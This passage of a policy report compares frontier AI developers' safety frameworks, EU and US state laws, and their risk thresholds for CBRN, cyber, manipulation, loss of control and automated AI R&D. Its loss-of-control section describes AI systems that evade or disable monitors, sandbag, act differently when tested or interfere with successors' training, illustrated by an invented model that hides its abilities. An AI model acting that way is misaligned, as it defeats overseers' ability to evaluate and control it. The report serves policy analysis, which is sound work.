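The main criticism is that developers are helping to write the rules by which others will judge them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that a few powerful companies write their own safeguards with almost no oversight. Under the proposal, government agencies would define hazard levels and independent examiners would work inside the companies. The proposal is about developers in general, not the Forum specifically, but the objection also applies to a body that only developers fund and govern. The proposed hazard levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, which is nearly the Forum's list. Adopting the proposal would therefore change who sets and checks the standards more than it would change which threats they cover.

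A conflict of interest could arise when the Forum advises governments. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum recommends narrow, precise definitions of the incidents that companies must report, and says those companies should help write them. A sound argument for narrow definitions is that regulators could otherwise miss a serious case among thousands of trivial reports. But narrow definitions would also spare the Forum's members work and embarrassment, and outsiders cannot know how much that influenced the recommendation.

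Outsiders see the published conclusions but not the discussions that led to them. The annual report does not name the outside biosafety experts or record any disagreement between them and the companies. When the Forum began, it promised to set up an advisory board within months, with members from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to its *Our purpose*. In September 2024, an earlier version of its *Our mission* still promised an advisory board, with members from academia and civil society. By September 2026, the text no longer included that promise and mentioned only the board of member companies.

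Some secrecy is justified. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* warns that publications on cyber threats could help attackers. The same concern justifies withholding jailbreaks and details of biological tests, but hardly justifies withholding the arguments for leaving a danger off the list.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that only developers have tested unreleased frontier models and run safeguards for millions of users. Guidance by people without this experience might call for tests that don't work or safeguards that nobody can build. This is a strong argument for involving companies in technical questions, such as how to draw out a model's full abilities, but a much weaker one for involving them in deciding how much danger the public should accept. The Frontier Model Forum agrees with its critics on this last point. It wrote in June 2025 that the final decision on trading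 risks against benefits requires "inclusive public discourse" and suitable governance structures. The Forum invited public comments on its jailbreak ratings until 21 December 2026, though it will review the comments in consultation with its members.

Competition law limits such cooperation. It generally forbids rivals to agree on prices or restrict supply together, so a promise among members to delay their models until everyone had better safeguards could attract a regulator's attention. Members also need to be careful when exchanging safety information, because details of an unreleased model's abilities could help a competitor plan its products. The Forum says it designed its sharing system to comply with antitrust law, but Meserole asked Congress in June 2026 for clearer guidance on what companies may share. These limits may be one reason the Forum publishes voluntary guidance and has no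 power to enforce it.

Three Forum members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly want a stronger body and plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which cites a report in The Information. The authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. It would be based on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Unlike FINRA, which answers to a federal agency, it would have no government oversight. The companies are planning it after their earlier proposal for a federally supervised body stalled. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

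## How laws in Europe and the United States fixed a common list of risks

While developers were planning their own standards body, the European Union and several American states were making safety frameworks a legal requirement. The new rules also specify which risks a framework must cover. The European rules list CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The American laws leave out manipulation and define cyberattacks more narrowly. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI now each have a compliance framework that covers all four European risks.

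### How the European code gained legal force

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The Act has little detail on how to do this, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the American research institute CSIS. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which 13 independent experts drew up.

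The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer that signs the voluntary code can follow it to show compliance with the binding Act, while one that refuses must show compliance another way. Signatories also expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Most of the large American developers signed, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

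The safety chapter (text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*) applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

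Signatories identify risks in two ways. They compile their own list, starting from possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples range from major accidents to loss of privacy and concentration of power. Whatever that search finds, signatories must also assess four specified risks:

- **CBRN:** making attacks or accidents with these weapons much easier to cause or much more harmful.
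- **Loss of control:** the causes listed include a model creating or improving other AI systems on its own, so automated AI R&D comes under this heading.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the targets can be a few people who make high-stakes decisions as well as large populations.

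The code is also stricter about these four risks. For any other risk, a company can choose a different kind of test if capability tiers don't suit it, but for these four it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will reach the next tier. Larkspur, the invented company, would therefore need to describe a level of manipulative ability that Heron lacks, find a way to measure it, and forecast when a later model might have it.

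Official guidance now covers smaller details, such as who in a company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is a legal analysis of the single measure on this subject. It distinguishes oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and includes a detailed checklist. Companies that use the checklist will probably describe their governance in similar terms. SaferAI had found most frameworks weak in this area.

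The Act's obligations for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Three weeks later it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office, described its earlier approach as very cooperative.

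### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic endorsed the law, arguing that it made existing good practice compulsory, so that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition grew. Anthropic also liked that the law lets companies choose their own safeguards.

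The legal definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI (2025) quoted in its framework of 30 December, has two parts. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
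- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's condition about supervision makes its cyber category narrower than Europe's. If a criminal used Heron to find weaknesses in a hospital network and directed every step of the attack, the European definition could cover the case, but California's wording on cyberattacks probably would not. A campaign of false but persuasive election messages would also fall outside California's definition unless it involved one of the listed acts.

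New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Both take effect at the start of 2027. The table uses CSIS's analysis to compare the three state laws with the European code.

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyberattacks | yes | with little human control | with little human control | with little human control |
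| Loss of control | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmful manipulation | yes | no | no | no |
| Scale of harm | no fixed figure | more than 50 people or $1 billion | more than 50 people or $1 billion | more than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Outside evaluation | required, with exceptions | optional, but developers disclose whether they used it | optional, but developers disclose whether they used it | required |
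| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

The state laws became more alike as they moved through their legislatures. An early version of RAISE would have set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths, forbidden developers to release models that posed too great a risk, and required outside evaluation. New York replaced the threshold with California's and dropped the other two provisions. It also copied California's rule for which developers to cover, which applies to those with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue of at least $500 million. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved towards it once one state had passed a version that industry could accept.

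A provision of California's law, quoted by METR, also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, can therefore affect what a company writes to satisfy the law.

CSIS argues that the European and American rules are similar because they evolved together, rather than because of the "Brussels effect", in which the size of the European market leads companies and governments elsewhere to adopt European rules. Many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners took part on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, and led one of the code's working groups after the governor vetoed the bill. Both sets of rules also drew on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used computing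 power to decide which models to cover.

CSIS's argument fits the laws well, since American legislators did not copy the European category of manipulation. It fits the companies' documents less well.

### What the companies wrote in response

A company subject to both sets of rules can save effort by writing one document for both. METR's example framework does this. It labels passages as coming from the code, SB 53 or other good practice, and always selects the code's four risks for assessment. A framework with those four headings can also satisfy California's shorter list.

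OpenAI describes its compliance framework of May 2026 as both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the one it keeps for the EU. The public framework's definitions of cyber offence and CBRN risk follow the code almost word for word. Its definition of loss of control starts with the European phrase about directing, modifying or shutting down a model and continues with California's list of crimes.

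OpenAI also took its figures for severe harm from California's law. Its definition mentions 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but not serious injuries, which the law also counts. The definition introduces these figures with "including", so it doesn't strictly rule injuries out. The new threshold is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.

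xAI's frameworks show European influence most clearly, because the company wrote for California's law before Europe's. Its December 2025 framework cites SB 53 and covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Six months later, xAI (2026) listed four "primary risk domains", adding harmful manipulation, and credited the list to the European code in a footnote. California had not changed its definition of catastrophic risk in that time, and European enforcement was five weeks away.

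Anthropic's case is less clear. Its December 2025 announcement of its compliance framework named cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. By July 2026, the company was describing the same framework as covering manipulation too. It may have added the category in between, or left it out of an announcement that was mainly about California.

Meta's 2026 framework has no category for manipulation, and in September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did not list the company as a signatory. The contrast with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI suggests that signing the code led them to include manipulation, but the evidence is weak. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act if it offers its most powerful models in Europe, and it may cover manipulation in documents that only regulators see.

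Other companies fit the pattern less well. Nvidia had not signed either, yet in 2025 METR found that its framework covered manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all signed by August 2025, but none of their frameworks that METR compared that December covered it. Google DeepMind did add the category soon after the code came out. Its first framework, from May 2024, lacked the category, but version 3.0, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates to 22 September 2025, included it. The dates suggest that the code and its approaching enforcement encouraged companies to add manipulation, but that some had reasons of their own.

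### Measuring the overlap

The overlap between two companies' lists is the number of risks that both name, divided by the number that at least one of them names. Identical lists score 100%, and lists with nothing in common score 0%.

The table applies this to OpenAI and xAI, using five risk categories. A company gets a "yes" only if its document treats the risk as a main category. Of the CBRN risks, OpenAI's 2025 policy tracks only biological and chemical weapons, but this counts as CBRN.

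| Risk | OpenAI, April 2025 | xAI, December 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyber offence | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Loss of control | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmful manipulation | no | no | yes | yes |
| Automated AI R&D | yes | no | no | no |

In 2025 the companies shared two of the four risks that either named. By mid-2026 they shared four out of four.

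This result depends on comparing different kinds of document. The 2025 figure uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the 2026 figure uses its compliance framework. But the Preparedness Framework is still in force, and OpenAI calls it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Comparing the Preparedness Framework with xAI's 2026 framework lowers the overlap to 40%, because the companies then share only two risks out of five.

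The choice of categories matters just as much. The European code treats AI that improves AI as one cause of loss of control. If the two count as a single category, OpenAI and xAI already listed the same three risks in 2025.

| Comparison | Shared risks | Risks named by either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, five categories | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 2026, with OpenAI's compliance framework | 4 | 4 | 100% |
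| 2026, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 2025, with loss of control and automated AI R&D merged | 3 | 3 | 100% |

xAI's addition of manipulation is the only change that appears under both choices. OpenAI covered persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework in 2023 but no longer tracked it in the 2025 version. Because of the law, OpenAI now covers the subject again, but only in the document it wrote for regulators.

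### Agreement on paper and in practice

Companies agree in practice about biological weapons and cyberattacks, which most of them covered before any law required it. Their agreement about manipulation is mostly limited to listing it as a risk. The code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, as it does for the other three risks, but OpenAI publishes none and calls its approach "exploratory." xAI has a section on how it addresses each of its other three risks, but none for manipulation. Both companies may have given the AI Office more detail than they published, but outsiders can't check.

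OpenAI's stated reason is that monitoring a model after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing it beforehand. This is plausible, because a persuasive message may look harmless until thousands of coordinated accounts post similar ones. But it also means that OpenAI would act after people had started misusing the model, whereas a threshold is meant to help developers prepare in advance. The code may require tiers that researchers do not yet know enough to define.

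Developers may not give equal attention to every threat under a shared heading. "CBRN" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against the first two. It says that much of the relevant nuclear information is classified, so it can't study the danger fully on its own. In December 2025 xAI judged the nuclear and radiological risk from its models acceptable, partly because governments tightly control the materials. Both explanations are reasonable, but they mean that the two companies' CBRN work is mostly on biological and chemical threats.

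xAI's framework also lost some detail as its list grew. The December 2025 version had two numerical limits for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model will lie under pressure. The dishonesty limit was lenient, but outsiders could at least compare it with a result. The June 2026 version refers only to "a set of benchmarks", without naming them or giving a limit.

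Anthropic's voluntary policy shows which risks the company chooses when no regulator has set the list. In July 2026, the policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated R&D. It had none for cyberattacks or manipulation, though both appeared in Anthropic's compliance framework. Anthropic says the policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where this differs from the law. Its view of the most important dangers therefore still differs from the regulators' list.

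The legal list could also discourage companies from looking for other risks. The code requires them to look beyond the specified four, and to include open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. Yet OpenAI and xAI name only those four main risks, though xAI says it may identify others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already found in 2025 that companies tend to stick to predefined categories. The AI Office could change this, since it can ask each company what its wider search found.

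### Federal proposals in 2026

The United States has no federal law requiring safety frameworks. The Trump administration spent much of 2026 trying to limit the state laws, and in March it recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would override them. Its position softened somewhat after April, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model could find software vulnerabilities. Officials considered requiring a government review before release, but the executive order issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

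On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. CSIS found that its section on frontier models closely follows the state laws in having developers write and publish a framework, assess the risks and reduce them. The draft also provides for independent organisations to verify companies' work, an idea Virginia and Connecticut have already enacted. In return, it would block state laws on AI development for three years. Companies would have one set of rules instead of several, but states could not strengthen theirs if the federal version proved too weak.

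Anthropic (2026) published a more demanding proposal the same month. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. Anthropic also set out ways for an agency to block dangerous models, such as going to court. It argued that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its proposal, and only on the subjects those rules covered.

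Anthropic's proposal lists four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated R&D. It omits manipulation and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are covered by Europe's list of four. It keeps California's general definition of catastrophic risk. If Congress adopted this list, companies would have a legal reason to treat automated R&D as a separate danger, which neither the European code nor SB 53 gives them.

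The administration instead chose a voluntary approach. After the White House accord of 29 September, Duball reported that the United States would keep relying on the major developers to regulate themselves. State law therefore remains the main source of binding American rules on which risks a framework must cover.

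## Which risks and thresholds still differ between companies

Compliance frameworks cover the same four risks because regulators chose those risks. The policies companies write for themselves vary more. In the table, "yes" means a company treats the risk as a main category, and "research" means it studies the risk without setting a threshold.

| Company and version | Biological and chemical weapons | Radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI R&D | Loss of control | Manipulation |
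|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | yes | research | yes | yes | research | no |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta, 2 (2026) | yes | no | yes | under loss of control | yes | no |
| Microsoft (December 2025) | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Amazon (December 2025) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
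| xAI (June 2026) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The rows for Microsoft and Amazon come from METR's comparison, so they may not include later revisions. xAI took its list from the European code, so its row is weak evidence of what the company considers most dangerous.

Biological and chemical weapons are the only danger that all seven companies treat as a main category. Some of the other differences are only in how companies group risks. Meta, for instance, puts automated AI R&D under loss of control instead of listing it separately. A difference matters more if the same test results could put a model over one company's threshold and under another's.

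### Manipulation

OpenAI's first framework had a category for persuasion, which the company removed in April 2025. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, it promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it passes five tests:

- There is a plausible path from the model to severe harm.
- Evaluations can measure the relevant ability.
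- The harm would meet OpenAI's definition of severe, for example by causing thousands of casualties.
- Nobody could cause the harm in the same way with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not meet the criteria. It cited its definition of severe harm but did not address each criterion separately. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. It said it would continue to ban political manipulation in its usage rules and investigate influence operations.

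Safety experts disagreed about the revision as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported that some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google says its early research suggested that manipulation is one of the areas where serious risks are most likely to arise, but it still calls the threshold exploratory.

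Although their lists of risks differ, both companies think that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Google keeps manipulation in its framework and uses these points to justify lighter protection of model weights. The companies disagree about whether a safety framework should cover slow harms that people may be able to reverse.

Meta takes the same position as OpenAI on this, but the two did not reach it independently. OpenAI says it based its five tests partly on Meta's earlier framework, and four of them still closely match the tests in Meta's current version. Meta leaves gradual or partly reversible harms to its other safety processes. Its cyber category includes a threshold for large-scale fraud, in which an AI system might win victims' trust over long conversations, but Meta has no threshold for a model that persuades thousands of people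 not to vote.

### Loss of control

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all have thresholds for AI that escapes human control, but each company looks for something different.

Google DeepMind looks mainly at a model's abilities. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its Critical Capability Levels and cover harm that would be significant but not severe. One concerns stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to discover and use details of the setting where the model runs). A model reaches this level if Google cannot rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

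Anthropic also considers how much people rely on a model and what it can access. Its risk category, formerly called "high-stakes sabotage", covers AI systems with heavy responsibilities, extensive access to sensitive assets, and a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. Anthropic worries that such a system could irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. It expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training or safety testing of its successors. Stealth still matters to Anthropic's conclusions, since its *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about this danger with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

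Meta's 2026 category covers two ways its own controls could fail. Meta could lose the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, which could happen if the model behaved differently in tests than in real use. It could also lose the ability to monitor the model after deployment, which could happen if the model disabled or evaded its monitors. Meta chose these outcomes because many routes to catastrophe involve them, whereas the final harm is hard to predict.

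OpenAI has no specific threshold for loss of control. It studies several related abilities, including long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use. It says the threat models for autonomy and self-replication are not yet mature enough for it to track these abilities fully. Some of the abilities it studies still affect its safeguards if a model has crossed a threshold for another danger.

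To see how far these approaches can diverge, suppose Heron, the model from the invented company Larkspur, works only as a public chatbot, has no access to Larkspur's internal systems, and often recognises tests and hides its abilities.

- Under Meta's approach, this behaviour matches one of the listed paths to loss of control.
- Under Google's, Heron reaches the tracked level only if it could also get around basic oversight well enough to threaten human control.
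- Under OpenAI's, Larkspur would need to adjust its test results for sandbagging.
- Under Anthropic's, Heron probably stays below the threshold, because nobody relies on it for anything critical.

If Larkspur then put Heron in charge of training its successor, Heron could cross Anthropic's threshold without gaining any new ability. In theory, Google judges the danger mostly by what a model can do, while Anthropic also considers how much power people have given it.

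### Cyberattacks and nuclear weapons

Anthropic's policy has had no formal category for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons since version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic says it wants to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems, and most cyberattacks would not be that severe.

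Anthropic addresses cyberattacks in its compliance framework and through its restrictions on Mythos, but its voluntary policy does not specify a level of hacking ability that outsiders could use to judge such decisions.

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI had said in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was still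 rewriting it in August.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. The definition does not specify which abilities would provide that much help.

Meta gives more numbers. It starts with simple hacking challenges and allows the model ten attempts at each. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta places it at the lowest risk level. Otherwise, Meta runs harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic corporate network without triggering an alarm. The 75% threshold is lower than it sounds, because a model that succeeds on only 13% of single attempts has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). This means Meta can notice a risky model while it is still unreliable.

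Companies differ on nuclear weapons more because of their access to evidence than because they see the danger differently. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its research list in 2025, largely because the work involves classified information, though it still regards nuclear risks as potentially very severe. Google DeepMind's tracked and critical CBRN thresholds both include nuclear weapons but don't separate them from biological ones. A "yes" in the nuclear column therefore doesn't show that a company can test for nuclear risks any better than OpenAI can.

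### Automated AI R&D

Companies disagree both about how much faster AI research must become and about what to compare it with.

| Company and level | What reaches the threshold | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, probably leading to further acceleration | For the doubling: both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI |
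| OpenAI, High | Help equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time, sustained for several months | For speed: the pace in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Historical rates |
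| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The human team |
| Meta | New abilities and behaviours emerge faster than the company can evaluate them | The company's own evaluation process |

Anthropic has revised its definition twice since February 2026. Version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, so Anthropic clarified in April that progress itself must double. Doubling productivity might not double progress, since researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

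The July revision made clear that AI does not meet Anthropic's threshold if it only prevents a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved Larkspur's rate of progress, but Heron's work keeps it at the usual pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without Heron, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic would not count this, because its threshold is meant to catch AI progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating.

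The exact multiple matters too. Suppose Larkspur's fastest sustained pace before Heron, which was also its pace in 2024, was one new generation of models every 20 weeks. With Heron, it makes the same improvement in 8 weeks. Larkspur is now 2.5 times as fast, so it would meet Anthropic's test of doubled progress if automation was a plausible main cause and further acceleration seemed likely. To meet OpenAI's speed test for Critical, it would have to get down to 4 weeks. Under Google's wording, someone would have to decide whether 2.5 times is "substantially" faster. Whether it meets Meta's threshold depends on whether it can evaluate a new model in 8 weeks.

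Companies also differ in whether a forecast is enough to cross a threshold. Anthropic can cross its threshold by expecting progress to double, which is partly how it did so in November. OpenAI's speed test requires the acceleration to have lasted for several months. OpenAI also has a leading indicator, the superhuman research agent, but a company relying on the speed test alone would have better evidence and less time to prepare, because it would learn that it had crossed the threshold only after months of faster progress.

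### Biological weapons: who gets help, and with what

Companies agree most about biological weapons, but even here the details of their thresholds can change the outcome.

| Company and level | Who gets help | Baseline | Weapon or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Not stated | Weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-funded team, including recent PhDs | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
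| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools of 2021 | Known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Not stated | Highly dangerous new threat, or a regulated one if the model works alone |
| Google DeepMind, tracked | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Significant but not severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, critical | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Severe harm |
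| Meta, known weapons | Low- and moderate-skill groups, or skilled ones | No general-purpose AI | Medium-impact weapon for the first, high-impact for the second |
| Meta, new weapons | Skilled group with extensive resources | No general-purpose AI | High-impact biological weapon with new capabilities |

Suppose Larkspur runs a trial in which three groups of 100 novices try to produce a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen. In the group using the tools of 2021, 10 people succeed, compared with 20 in the group using today's web but no generative AI and 32 in the group using Heron. None of these thresholds specifies how large an improvement must be, so suppose Larkspur requires the success rate to double.

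Heron makes novices 3.2 times as likely to succeed when measured against OpenAI's baseline, so it reaches OpenAI's High threshold. The figure is only 1.6 against Google DeepMind's baseline, so Heron stays below that company's threshold. The figures differ because of material people have added to the web since 2021, such as clearer laboratory guides. Google DeepMind does not date its baseline. If it means today's web without AI, the two baselines will move further apart each year, and the thresholds will increasingly differ in strictness.

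In a second trial, the companies could disagree about whether the harm is severe enough. Suppose that 60 novices succeed with Heron, enough to pass at either baseline, but the real pathogen would probably kill dozens of people, not thousands. Google DeepMind's tracked level seems designed for cases like this, and Meta might count the pathogen as a medium-impact weapon. Anthropic's threshold would probably not apply, because it requires the potential for catastrophic damage. It is less clear whether OpenAI's High threshold would apply, because it covers "known" threats without setting a minimum number of deaths, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties.

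Finally, Heron might be useless to novices but help a well-funded team design a new pathogen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each have a threshold for models that help experts do this. Google DeepMind's thresholds mention only people with low to medium resources, so whether they cover this case depends on whether a team with millions of dollars counts as having medium resources. If it does, the difference is mostly wording. Otherwise, Google DeepMind is much more concerned about how many people could make a weapon than about what a few experts could achieve.

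### Meta's lower bar for a model's contribution

Meta's earlier framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a path to catastrophe. Read strictly, this means the attacker could not succeed without that model. Version 2 mainly considers whether a model could "substantially contribute", which is a lower threshold because a model can meet it even if the attacker has other sources of help.

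Suppose Heron and a model from Quill, the other invented company, can each teach a novice the same missing laboratory step. Neither uniquely enables the attack, because the novice could use the other. If both companies used Meta's old wording, each could release its model on the grounds that the other's was just as dangerous. Under the new wording, both models would reach High if the missing step was a substantial part of the work.

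Meta still uses the phrase "uniquely enable" in part of its definition of Critical, its highest level. A model can reach Critical if continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if its release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough in the planned setting. A model that is dangerous only if released would therefore be High but not Critical if attackers could get the same help from a rival's model.

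## What a company must do once a threshold is crossed

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all require safeguards, a written assessment and a decision by senior people once a model reaches a threshold. They differ on when the safeguards are due, how good they have to be, and whether anyone outside the company checks them.

### When safeguards are due

| Company and version | Before release | During development |
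|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Keep its current protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong; other steps vary by danger | No fixed condition, apart from a few cases that depend on rivals |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | At High, security controls; at Critical, safeguards too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
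| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Safeguards that bring the risk to an "acceptable level" | Adequate protection of the weights |
| Meta, 2 (April 2026) | Safeguards that cut the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model | At Critical, catastrophic risks "within acceptable levels" |

OpenAI's halt is the strictest rule in the table, and it was tested in the case of the company's model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and paused all internal work on the model except work that already met new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models. That pause was partly a response to an earlier incident in which other OpenAI models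 breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released it two days later.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its rule, because Version 2 does not specify whether "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger the halt, or where OpenAI has to set out the safeguards that would end the halt. OpenAI could argue that it specified those safeguards in August and let each piece of work resume once that work complied with them. A critic could reply that a framework is meant to set the standard before the model arrives, and OpenAI wrote it afterward.

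The new safeguards still had drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate defensive work.

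Meta has moved towards letting work continue. According to its change log, the response to a Critical model went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to a High one from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But if a model does well on simple hacking tests, Meta provisionally rates it High and holds back deployment until it has finished harder tests.

Anthropic ties its duties least closely to crossing a threshold. In November it declared its threshold for automated AI R&D met. For that threshold, it plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, and to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It publishes such goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its progress, but calls them "not hard commitments".

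### Protecting the weights

RAND sorts the protection of model weights into five levels, according to the attackers that each should withstand:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- **Level 3:** criminal syndicates and insiders.
- **Level 4:** routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
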